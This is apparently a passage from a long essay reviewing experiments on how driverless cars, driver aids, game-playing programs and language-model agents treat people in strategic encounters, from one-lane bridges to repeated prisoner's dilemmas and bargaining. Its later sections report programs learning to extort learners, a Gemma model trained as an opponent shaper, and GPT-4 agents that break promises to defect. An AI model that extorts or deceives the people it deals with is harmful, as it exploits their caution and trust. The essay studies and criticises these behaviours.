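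A punishment like the one on the bridge would be useless here, because it works by delaying someone in a hurry and this man had time to spare. About all the car could threaten to do is hit him or nearly hit him, which is far out of proportion to a prank.

*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a more deliberate case from Denver. A man stops driverless taxis by pulling his own car in front of them, traps them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. He did this seven times in October, and Waymo puts the cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office did not press charges, citing a lack of damage, but said it was collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. A more assertive taxi would be no better off, since it would have no gap to drive into. Harassment of this kind is a reason for better enforcement, not evidence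 that cars need to be bolder in traffic.

Enforcement helps much less on the bridge, where no police officer will see a driver push in ahead of a robotaxi and the loss is a few seconds. Probably only the car itself could deter that driver.

### Defending a turn and taking one

Karpus and colleagues warn that if companies and lawmakers let it be known that AI will always be benevolent, people may find it easier to exploit. A promise to yield in every conflict therefore disadvantages passengers and the traffic behind them. Together with the bridge experiment, this is a good argument against cars that give up their turn whenever someone challenges them.

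This does not mean the car may do whatever works. Cooper and colleagues' punishment already goes further than defending the car's own turn, because in a punishing round the car takes the bridge first even when the driver started closer and the turn was theirs. One could defend this as a penalty, but it is a harsh one for a gain of 2 cents, and it would also punish a driver who had honestly misjudged which car was closer.

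The penalty would also be hard to apply on real roads. The car would have to meet the same driver again, or it would punish the wrong person. A fleet could solve this by sharing number plates, but then a private company would be recording drivers' offences and deciding their punishments. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also delay everyone else waiting to cross. Refusing to yield when the car has priority avoids most of these difficulties, because it requires no memory of past encounters and deprives the other driver of nothing they were entitled to. The car can also do this safely by stopping where it is instead of reversing.

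None of these studies supports taking other people's turns. Eight of the 55 people at the bridge never bullied the car, yet a car that always bullied would have taken half of their crossings from them. A finding that Americans on average cooperate less with machines does not show how the particular American waiting at a junction will behave. Even if lost time gives a car's passengers a moral claim to have it defend their turn, that claim covers only their own turn.

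A company has a financial reason to make its cars do more than defend themselves. On the bridge, always bullying was the most profitable policy whether or not humans bullied, so a developer that cites bad drivers to justify making cars assertive may also be gaining time at the expense of good ones. An outsider could check this by running the car against a test driver who always follows the rule, since a car that only defends itself would never take that driver's turn.

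Such a check works only where there is a rule about whose turn it is. When two cars meet between parked vans, or a lane ends in heavy traffic, each side may believe it was there first, and a car "defending its turn" may look to the other driver as if it is taking theirs.

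## Automatic steering that removes the risk of a crash

When no rule decides who goes first, two drivers who meet repeatedly can share the road fairly by taking turns giving way, which is called reciprocity. Neighbours on a street narrowed by parked vans may do this for years without discussing it. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested what happens to this turn-taking when cars can avoid a crash by themselves. The machines in the experiment only brake or swerve before a collision, as some cars on sale already do, and don't plan around people or try to win anything.

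The 300 participants worked in pairs from home. Each drove a palm-sized robot car through a web browser, using the view from a camera on the car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a miniature road with room for only one. A driver could earn up to $1.50 per round, minus 5 cents for every second they took to reach the far end. Swerving off the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and a crash cost both drivers the whole bonus for that round. Each pair played ten rounds. Both drivers always had the same equipment, and knew it:

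- Under manual control, the car only gave a warning when it came close to the other one.
- With automatic braking, it also stopped once, at a fixed distance.
- With automatic steering, it swerved off the road at the last moment.
- With both aids, it stopped once and, if the driver pressed on, slowed by 75% and then swerved.

In the main experiment, half of the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

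### How the aid changes the payoffs

Let b be what a driver earns on a clear road, and c the smaller amount that a driver loses by swerving. The table gives one driver's payoff.

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver goes straight** | 0 | b |
| **Driver swerves** | b − c | b − c |

This is a game of chicken in which the payoff for a crash is 0. Automatic steering replaces that 0 with b − c*, where c* is what the driver loses by letting the car swerve at the last moment. If p is the chance that the other driver goes straight, going straight earns b − pc* on average, while swerving always earns b − c. A driver should therefore swerve only if p is greater than c/c*. The same rule covers manual control, with c* equal to b, because a driver who crashes loses all of b.

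Suppose b is 10, c is 4, and a last-moment swerve results in a loss of 3 because the car spends less time off the road. With both aids, the loss is 6 because the car also stops and slows down.

| Equipment | Payoff if both go straight | Swerve only if the chance that the other goes straight is above |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 0 | 40% |
| Automatic steering | 7 | no chance is high enough |
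| Braking and steering | 4 | 67% |

If c* is no larger than c, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver does. The aid has then removed the only reason to swerve in a single round.

The payoffs in Shirado and colleagues' table don't fit their description of the new game as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both defect do worse than two who both cooperate, but here two drivers who both go straight get 7 each, and two who both swerve get 6. Both drivers could do better only by taking turns, which averages 8. Even that benefit exists only if c* is more than half of c, so if an automatic swerve lowers payoffs little enough, drivers gain nothing from reciprocity.

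### What the drivers did

Under manual control without messages, only one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds and the pair crashed in 10.7%. In about half of the rounds both swerved, leaving the road unused. With automatic braking, only one driver gave way more often, in 48.6% of rounds (p = 0.013), but crashes did not fall significantly. Automatic steering did reduce crashes (p = 0.005), but only one driver gave way in just 4.7% of rounds.

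The next table shows how often giving way was part of a pattern of turn-taking.

| Equipment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

To take turns, one driver has to give way early enough for the other to notice and drive through, and the other has to give way in return later. Automatic braking helped with the first part, because drivers slowed down and had time to see what the other was doing. With automatic steering, they sped up. Without messages, they left the swerve to the car 88.3% of the time, and when one driver did swerve before the car did, it was often too late for the other to benefit.

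Messages helped with the second step, but drivers with automatic steering sent one only 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% under manual control. Often the cars had already passed each other before the message could appear. In overhead footage from Sony CSL's *Reciprocity in hybrid systems of humans and machines*, one pair with automatic steering swerves together round after round and never sends a message, while another pair under manual control takes turns and never gets close enough to set off the warning.

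The results for the combined aid are harder to explain. Taking turns again had the highest payoff, and without messages drivers gave way about as often as they did with braking alone. But turn-taking stayed at 5.3% even when drivers could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that an aid may also stop people from seeing the road as a shared problem, whatever the payoffs. This is possible, but each condition had only 15 pairs. Even the 24.7% under manual control is only 37 rounds, which could have come from four or five cooperative pairs.

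In the slide talk *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) calls the wider pattern "AI-powered individualism". One piece of evidence is a score that rates driving from selfish to altruistic, on which purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% under manual control to 79.3% with automatic steering. But the score does not count automatic swerves as giving way, so if two drivers go straight and leave the steering to their cars, it classes both as purely self-interested. Because the score measures what drivers do, it might class a considerate person who had nothing to gain by swerving the same way.

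### Was anything lost?

Drivers with automatic steering reached the end of the road 2.5 seconds sooner on average than those under manual control, which earned them another 12.5 cents a round. They even earned more than pairs in other conditions who had managed to take turns. The aid raised the pair's combined earnings, although Shirado and colleagues had expected it to reduce their combined welfare.

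Among pairs who could send messages, those under manual control earned 14.7% less than those with automatic steering. The researchers call this difference a surcharge for the opportunity to reciprocate, but they assigned the equipment at random, so no driver chose to pay it. The survey after the game is better evidence that people care about more than speed, because drivers were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, regardless of how much they themselves had earned.

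Automatic steering would look like a clear success in a test that counted only crashes and journey times. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that the loss of reciprocity showed up only because the researchers tracked concessions from round to round. This loss might not matter much if the aid always worked and everyone had it, but drivers who have stopped giving way are in more trouble when the aid is missing.

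Another 30 pairs, all with messages, had automatic steering for only half of the game. In 15 of them it turned on after the fifth round, and drivers soon gave way less, drove faster and swerved later. In the other 15 it turned off after the fifth round, and the researchers told both drivers. Their driving did not change significantly, and they gave way no more often than expected of pairs who had kept the aid (p = 0.826), even though going straight could again end in a head-on crash.

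Switching off the aid did not quickly bring back the caution it had made unnecessary. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the aid's effect persists and that recovery may take time and effort. The evidence is limited to 15 pairs and five rounds, too little to rule out a moderate recovery or to show how long the effect lasts. These pairs had also never taken turns with each other, so they had no shared habit to return to. Comparing them with new pairs in their first five rounds of manual driving would show whether the aid had a lasting effect or only delayed the start of learning.

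### Physical and virtual cars

People might treat a toy car on a screen as a video game. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, therefore compared the robot cars with virtual copies, using 240 people in 120 pairs. The controls, the bonus and the view from the car were almost the same in both settings, and participants knew which one they were in. Without automatic steering, the results were as follows:

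| | Virtual cars | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, no messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking, no messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

Physical cars led to fewer crashes, and to more turn-taking when drivers could send messages. With automatic steering, no pair took turns in either setting.

The figures for physical cars are almost identical to those from 2023, and Shirado and colleagues do not say whether both sets come from the same sessions, so only the virtual half is clearly a new test. The main analysis also treats 1,200 rounds as separate observations, although the ten rounds played by each pair are closely related, so its p-values are probably too small. However, pairs with automatic steering never took turns, and that result is convincing without the p-values.

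One participant wrote, "I knew that the automatic steering would save me," and therefore accelerated as hard as possible. Another "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". One of those who had to steer for themselves described taking turns and added, "I am courteous in real life." All were playing for small bonuses, and none could be hurt. On a real road, few people would drive straight at an oncoming car to save two seconds, however good the automatic steering. Drivers seem more likely to brake a little later or leave the other party to move first.

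### When only one driver has the aid

The experiments gave both drivers the same equipment, so neither could use it to exploit the other's caution, but real cars differ. Suppose only one of the two cars has automatic steering, the payoffs are the same as before, and one car's swerve is enough to prevent a crash. The driver with automatic steering still does best to go straight. If the other driver knows about the aid and trusts it, they should go straight too. The equipped car then swerves every time, so its driver is in the same position as the cautious car that people bullied on the one-lane bridge.

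The result reverses if the other driver doesn't know about the aid. They see a car coming fast with no sign of turning, and a cautious person gives way. Doubt about whether the aid works can have the same effect, because even a small risk of a crash is enough to make a cautious driver yield. The driver with the aid runs the same risk, but has used the system before and probably trusts it more. So the people most afraid of a crash concede the most, and the driver who benefits may not realise they are exploiting anyone's caution. A ban on programming cars to be assertive would not prevent this, because the driver, not the car, is being assertive.

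*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, including Shirado, 2022) models the case in which other drivers do learn that a machine will always avoid them. In the model, people gradually shift towards whatever behaviour has benefited them most in the short term, and a machine that is always cautious eventually makes everyone else aggressive. In one simulation, a driverless car meets a human driver on a narrow paved road edged with gravel. When the human refuses to slow down, the careful car has to move onto the gravel, where it may crash. In one version, the risk per meeting rises from 0.078% when both are careful to 0.109% once the human has learned not to slow down. But in two of the four versions the risk falls, in one of them from 0.057% to 0.044%. Slowing down can itself be dangerous, for instance in fast traffic. The model assumes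 that people ignore such small risks, so it shows what could happen if drivers learned this way but is not evidence that they do.

Evidence from ordinary cars is less direct. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, based on interviews with 60 drivers in Australia, reports that over-reliance and complacency were common and that drivers' tolerance of risk had shifted. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* describes research on nearly 200,000 vehicles in which the effect on driving habits varied by system. Both make it more plausible that drivers rely on real safety systems, but neither shows that those drivers give way less often.

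Designers can influence whether people give way without giving up the protection. In the experiments, people stopped giving way when the automatic swerve was no worse for them than steering aside themselves. When the car also stopped and slowed down first, they began to give way again. This made the journey slower, and a company selling cars on convenience may not want that for its customers, even if it would help the people they meet.

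## Programs that extort people in repeated games

Drivers who met the same pushy car many times learned to stop giving way to it. But learning can also make a player easier to exploit. A player who always switches to whatever gives the best result will concede to a stubborn opponent, and someone can design a program to take advantage of this. Researchers have studied such programs in simple repeated games, sometimes against people but often only against other software.

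### A stubborn program against a learner

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, describe a strategy they call Bully. It acts as the leader in a leader–follower game, choosing the action that gives it the highest payoff when the other player makes a best response. It repeats that action every round and leaves the other player to adjust.

Stone and Littman's interest came from auctions of radio spectrum, where bidders may not negotiate openly but can threaten each other through their bids. Their slides, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, give an example in which two bidders both want licence 63. One outbids the other on licence 37, which the rival had been winning, and bids $13,000,037 for licence 63. It uses the last two digits to signal that its bid on 37 is retaliation for the rival's bidding on 63.

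In their version of chicken, a player receives these payoffs:

| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Player presses** | 3.5 | 1 |

Like any leader in chicken, Bully does best to press, which earns it 3.5 whenever the other player yields.

The opponent was a simple learning program, not a person. It estimated what each action was worth and updated the estimates after every round. It usually took the action with the higher estimate, but one time in ten it chose at random, in case the other action had become better. Against Bully, pressing always earns 1 and yielding always earns 1.5, so the learner soon yields except when a random choice makes it press, which happens in 5% of rounds. Bully should then average 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, which is what Littman and Stone measured at the end of 30,000 rounds. The learner averages about 1.48.

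Godfather, another strategy tested, offers a fair deal and punishes refusals, which in chicken is the same as tit-for-tat. It earned between 2.85 and 2.95 against the learners, less than Bully earned. But two Godfathers playing each other get 3 each, while two Bullies get 1 each because neither ever backs down.

Littman and Stone write that in the game of chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid", an idea close to Kahn's "rationality of irrationality". Two clever players would each put off learning for as long as possible, so deciding who learns first would be another game of chicken.

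### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Bully does badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more but two players who both defect do worse than two who both cooperate. The game's name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by betraying the other. These are the usual payoffs to one player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
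| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

In this game, the best response to a player who always defects is to defect too, so Bully averaged only 1.2 against the simple learner. To get concessions here, a program has to give the other player a reason to make them.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do this and still take an unfair share. Let P be the program's average payoff over a long game and H the human's. An extortionate strategy enforces the relation

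P − 1 = χ(H − 1)

where χ (chi) is a number above 1 that the program's designer chooses. Since both players get 1 if they always defect, P − 1 and H − 1 are what each gains from cooperation. The program's gain is always χ times the human's.

The program needs to remember only the previous round. The table shows how this works for a strategy with χ = 3, which researchers later tested on people. "Gain" means the payoff minus 1.

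| Previous round | Program's gain | Human's gain | Program's gain − 3 × human's gain | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 69.2% |
| Only the program cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0% |
| Only the human cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7 | 53.8% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each figure in the last column is 1 if the program has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus one thirteenth of the figure in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, this gives 1 − 4/13, or 69.2%. The amount added is the change in the program's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate cannot rise or fall forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so the program's gain is three times the human's, whatever the human does.

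A human who cooperates in every round gets 1.91 per round on average, and the program gets 3.73, well above the 3 it would earn from full mutual cooperation. If the human always defects, both get 1. If the human cooperates at random half the time, the human gets 1.52 and the program gets 2.56. So the human earns the most by always cooperating, even though the program then defects in 36% of rounds.

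Bully enforces a relation of the same form in Littman and Stone's game of chicken. If the other player presses, both get 1. If the other player yields, Bully gets 3.5 and the other player gets 1.5. Bully's gain over 1 is therefore five times the other player's, however often the other player yields.

An extortionate program wins in the prisoner's dilemma because nothing the human does will change its strategy. Its success does not depend on the human being more afraid, since the program loses more than the human if cooperation breaks down (2.73 a round, compared with 0.91). It would be exploiting caution only if the human could not withstand even the smaller loss, as might be true of a poor tenant who bargains with a large landlord.

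Press and Dyson's prediction concerns opponents who move towards whatever raises their own payoff. A person may instead think about what the other side wants, and refuse to cooperate in the hope of forcing a better deal. Becks and Milinski (2019) point out in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* that people similarly turn down unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even though both sides then get nothing.

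### Sixty people against four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested the prediction on 60 first-year students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs and earned a tenth of a euro per point. Two of the programs were extortionate. The "strong" one was the strategy in the table above, and the "mild" one kept one and a half times the human's gain.

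The other two programs were generous. They opened by cooperating, always cooperated after the human cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after the human defected. When the pair fell short of full cooperation, the program bore more of the shortfall than the human did.

| Program | People | Program's earnings per round if the human always cooperated | Program's actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
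| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.373 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.331 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.300 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.300 | €0.237 |

The extortioners earned more than every one of their human opponents. People who faced strong extortion made about €0.128 a round, and the program's gain over mutual defection was a little more than three times theirs, close to what the formula requires. But the extortioners earned less than the generous programs, because they had a larger share of much smaller gains. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs.

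The difference grew during the game. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortioners, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

Against a program that extorted strongly, a person who cooperated 10% less earned 1.1 cents less a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues call this a form of costly punishment, and note that the ratio of the two losses is similar to those in experiments where people can pay to fine each other. More than half of the participants said afterwards that they had cared about equality.

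Some of the refusals may have been simple reciprocity. People cooperated 81.1% of the time if the program had cooperated in the previous round and 22% of the time if it had not. Someone who reciprocates will end up cooperating with a generous program. An extortioner opens by defecting and never cooperates after both players have defected, so the same person will defect against it for the whole game, even without wanting to punish it. Hilbe and colleagues accept that such reciprocal behaviour can have several causes.

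The participants were not told that they faced a computer. According to a later reanalysis, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, they were told only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds." Many probably assumed that the opponent was another student, who might feel the punishment and behave differently.

### When extortion paid

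Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students in Hangzhou, using the strong extortionate and strong generous programs. They told some students that the opponent was a fixed computer program and others only that it was a "fixed opponent". They ran some games for about 60 rounds and others for about 500.

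| | Opponent's nature not disclosed | Told it was a computer |
|---|---|---|
| **About 60 rounds** | Generous program earned more | No significant difference |
| **About 500 rounds** | Generous program earned more | Extortionate program earned more |

In the long games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. People cooperated about equally with both, 68.4% of the time with the extortioner and 64.5% with the generous program. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first hundred rounds to 75.7% in the last hundred. By the end, the extortioner was averaging 3.13 points, more than it could have earned if both sides had always cooperated. The payoff relations imply that its opponents averaged about 1.65 points a round, while people facing the generous program averaged about 2.75.

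In the long games, people who weren't told they faced a machine cooperated with the extortioner less as the rounds went by. Knowing that the opponent is a machine may matter because a fixed program, unlike a person, can't learn from being punished, so punishing it only costs the punisher money. People may also be less offended by unfair treatment from a machine. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would give in as much to a human they knew was following a fixed strategy.

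It seems right that a machine should identify itself, but doing so may remove the resistance that protects people from extortion. If a company does review and change the program's behaviour, telling people so might restore some of that resistance. Wang and colleagues mention a stronger protection, the option to leave. Their participants could only cooperate or defect, but a customer can often go to a competitor.

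Experiments between people suggest that someone may choose to extort when there is a reward for finishing ahead. Becks and Milinski had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner, and ten of the 18 players with this chance succeeded. Many of them played much like extortioners and did not become more cooperative when their partners fought back. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in pairs where nobody could win one, so extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus.

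A developer could create the same incentive as the bonus by accident, by training or judging a negotiating program on whether it beats the other side instead of on how much it earns. People were also less willing to play again with extortioners, a drawback that the players' earnings did not show. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), their willingness to play with the same partner again averaged 2.0 for generous partners and 5.1 for extortioners who were the only player in the pair able to win the bonus.

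Whether extortion works also depends on the structure of the game. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion just ended cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that unequal power between the players makes extortion more common, and cites earlier experiments in which extortion worked within groups that had to raise a fixed sum together. Their situation resembles chicken, because each member would like the others to pay but all suffer if the total falls short.

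### Playing chicken 150 times

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, chicken can end in a crash. In *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) had people play chicken 150 times in a row against an artificial agent. Two cars on a screen drove towards each other for three seconds, and the participant could press a key to avoid a crash. If only one player avoided, that player lost 300 points and the other gained 300. If both avoided, neither gained or lost points. If they crashed, each lost 1,000.

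The researchers set the agent to take turns for the first 50 rounds, press nearly all the time for the next 50, and take turns again for the last 50. They told some participants that the opponent was a person and others that it was a computer. They analysed the results of 18 people.

People lost about 650 points a round in the middle phase, although they could have limited their losses to 300 a round by always yielding. If the agent pressed every time, people pressed too in about half of the rounds. Runs of crashes became more common, then fell almost to their earlier level when the agent changed back. The agent would have lost about 350 points a round by always pressing, whereas Bully had prospered against a learning program.

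Fifty rounds is a short time to learn in, and people lost only points when they crashed, so they risked little by refusing to yield. Someone facing a real car would probably yield sooner. The phases meant to be fair were also not very fair. People lost about 480 points a round in them, still more than if they had always yielded. Kim and colleagues looked for turn-taking in every set of three consecutive rounds and found it about five times in the first phase. They calculated that two players choosing at random would have produced it seven or eight times.

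People who believed they were playing a person took turns with the agent about twice as often as those who knew it was a computer. The evidence is weak because there were so few participants (p = 0.03), but it fits the finding that Americans cooperate less with machines.

A much larger experiment also suggests that people respond to more than the payoffs. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, had 320 people play two 50-round games, either both chicken, both the prisoner's dilemma, or one of each. Participants believed they were playing other people, but their opponents were scripts, one of which kept pressing for as long as the participant yielded. A computer model of human learning predicted participants' choices better when it included trust in the other player than when it included only what participants had learned about the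 game.

### Programs that learn to extort

People designed Bully and the extortionate strategies by hand. A program can also find such strategies through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. If the opponent is learning too, the program's actions affect both the current game and how the opponent will play later ones. Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect opponent shaping. In the experiments that follow, both players are software unless the text mentions people.

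In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained a program called M-FOS on two levels. On the lower level, M-FOS and an opponent play a repeated game, and the opponent then changes its strategy slightly in the direction that would have earned it more. On the upper level, M-FOS picks its strategy for the next repeated game. Training rewards M-FOS for its total score over 100 such games, so it can gain by sacrificing some points early to make the opponent more useful later. The researchers gave it no information about how the opponent learns and no instruction to extort.

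In the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent averaged −2.14, so the opponent did worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS first copied the opponent's moves until the opponent had learned to cooperate. Then it switched back and forth between extortion and plain defection, so the opponent kept adapting to a strategy that M-FOS had already dropped.

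That trick only works on a slow learner, so Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that knew M-FOS's next strategy in advance and played the best response to it. Against this opponent, M-FOS instead learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion, averaging −0.71. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this as a case of a learning program rediscovering a strategy, and notes that human theorists had identified this one only within the past fifteen years.

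The game of chicken used to test M-FOS had the same payoffs as the earlier game, except that a crash cost each side 100. M-FOS averaged 0.97 against a simple learner, which averaged −1.03, so the learner yielded in nearly every round. An older shaping method called LOLA, which calculates how its own choices will change the opponent's next step of learning, did almost as well, averaging 0.94. LOLA began to play aggressively after a single update. But when two LOLA programs played each other, neither backed down and they averaged −85.96, close to the result of crashing in every round.

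LOLA also beat M-FOS, by 0.87 to −0.94, because it committed while M-FOS was still playing a random opening strategy. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening strategy, M-FOS won by 0.5 to −1.5. The advantage went to whichever program committed first, as Schelling's account would predict. Competing for that advantage cut even the winner's score to half of what it had taken from a simple learner.

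Later work has found the same behaviour with other methods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports extortion-like strategies in a game where players collect coins on a grid. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that Press and Dyson's formula fits the strategies its agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma well, but does not fit random strategies. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025), Dimou and McAvoy extend the theory beyond the simple, endless games for which Press and Dyson proved it.

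Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that a language model can also learn to exploit its opponent. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to play repeated games by choosing a letter in each round. When both copies learned in the ordinary way, each run of chicken ended with one copy always yielding, but which one varied between runs. When one copy was trained as a shaper, meaning that it learned to influence how the other copy learned, it soon stopped yielding and won every time, by an average of 2.98 points to 1.01. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent scored 0.10.

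Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied how readily the opponent yielded at the start. The shaper turned aggressive faster against opponents that began by yielding more, and these opponents ended up slightly worse off, earning 1.00 points a round in chicken compared with 1.05 for the least yielding. The difference is tiny because all the opponents lost almost everything they could. Still, the shaper treated accommodating opponents more harshly without being told to, much as the merging car took more room from cautious drivers.

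The same method can also help the other player, depending on the game and the reward. In a stag hunt, ordinary learners usually played safe instead of cooperating and averaged 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. When the researchers gave the shaper its highest reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, every run ended in cooperation.

Extortion can even lead to cooperation when each player can extort the other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma against many different opponents. The agents learned to recognise an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a 100-round game. The researchers then stopped training one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. But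 when the researchers trained two such extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating.

This is encouraging for programs that deal with other programs, but less so for people. An extortioner became cooperative because its opponent pushed back just as skilfully while both kept training. Like the agent whose training had stopped, a person who meets a finished product can adapt during the encounter but can't change how the product behaves. The result also comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where failing to agree is only moderately bad. In the game of chicken, two LOLA programs both pushed and crashed into each other.

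*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a test of caution. In repeated games of chicken, it pairs learning agents with simulated humans who weigh losses more heavily than gains. In two of its three settings, when both players could learn, both players' average rewards approached zero as each tried to avoid losses. The ordinary agents therefore did not profit from the simulated humans' fear of losing in those settings. But the agents had no training in shaping, and the simulated humans follow a formula.

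Real people have played games with learning machines in experiments, but those games were much less adversarial. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports that when a person and a machine keep adapting to each other, they settle where game theory predicts. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), people recruited online tried to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible, and its size depended on both their action and the machine's. The machine's algorithm led the pair to the outcome that was best for the human, so the human had no reason to resist.

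It is harder to predict whether a program trained to extort software could also extort people. Many of the students in Kiel and Hamburg seem to have refused small gains out of resentment, which simple learning programs never do. An agent that had practised only on such programs might therefore provoke people and earn less than a generous agent. But the students in Hangzhou, who knew they faced a fixed program and had 500 rounds to get used to it, behaved much more like the simple learners.

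## Language-model agents that bargain with people

The programs in the repeated games could only choose between two moves. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also plead, set a deadline or announce that an offer is final. Failed talks don't cause a crash, but a seller may lose a sale they badly need, and some people will give up money just to end an unpleasant exchange. Companies already use such agents. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart's chatbots for negotiating with suppliers and a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS.

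### Fair, generous and selfish agents

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Each student played ten rounds and knew they would have a new partner in every round. Before choosing, the partners sent each other two messages, in which they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Some students played with other students and the rest with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

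The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative agent tried to help its partner and raise their joint score. The selfish agent tried to raise only its own score. The fair agent balanced these two aims, with a slight preference for itself. The prompts didn't specify which moves to choose or whether to keep promises. The table covers only the half of the students who knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The other half knew only that a partner could be either, and the main results were the same for them.

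| Agent's persona | People's cooperation, compared with human partners | Agent's promises | What people expected other participants to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | No significant difference (0.11 standard deviations lower, p = 0.3) | Broke some | Cooperate |
| Cooperative | 0.52 standard deviations lower | Kept them | Opinions split |
| Selfish | 0.97 standard deviations lower | Broke many | Defect |

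The selfish agents failed because people stopped cooperating with them. The agents got people to agree to cooperate about as often as human partners did, but then usually defected.

People had no such complaint about the cooperative agents. They rated these agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, and thought their messages were better than the fair agents'. Yet people broke promises to the cooperative agents more often than to the fair ones. People lose nothing by exploiting an agent that cooperates whatever happens, as with the car that always backed off the one-lane bridge.

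The fair agents sometimes defected after promising not to. People who read the agents' reasoning judged that they did so mostly to avoid being cheated or ending up with less than their partner. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all three groups, and its coefficients imply that people cooperate most when agents break about 18% of their promises. This evidence is too weak to justify building a negotiator that breaks promises at that rate, because the three kinds of agent differed in much more than how often they kept their word, and Wang and colleagues say that their findings are correlations.

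It is also unclear why people treated the fair agents so well. Partners changed every round, so no one could gain later by cooperating now. The best predictor of whether someone cooperated was how much cooperation they expected from other participants, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agents established cooperation as a norm. But participants reported these expectations in a survey after the games, and those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did the same.

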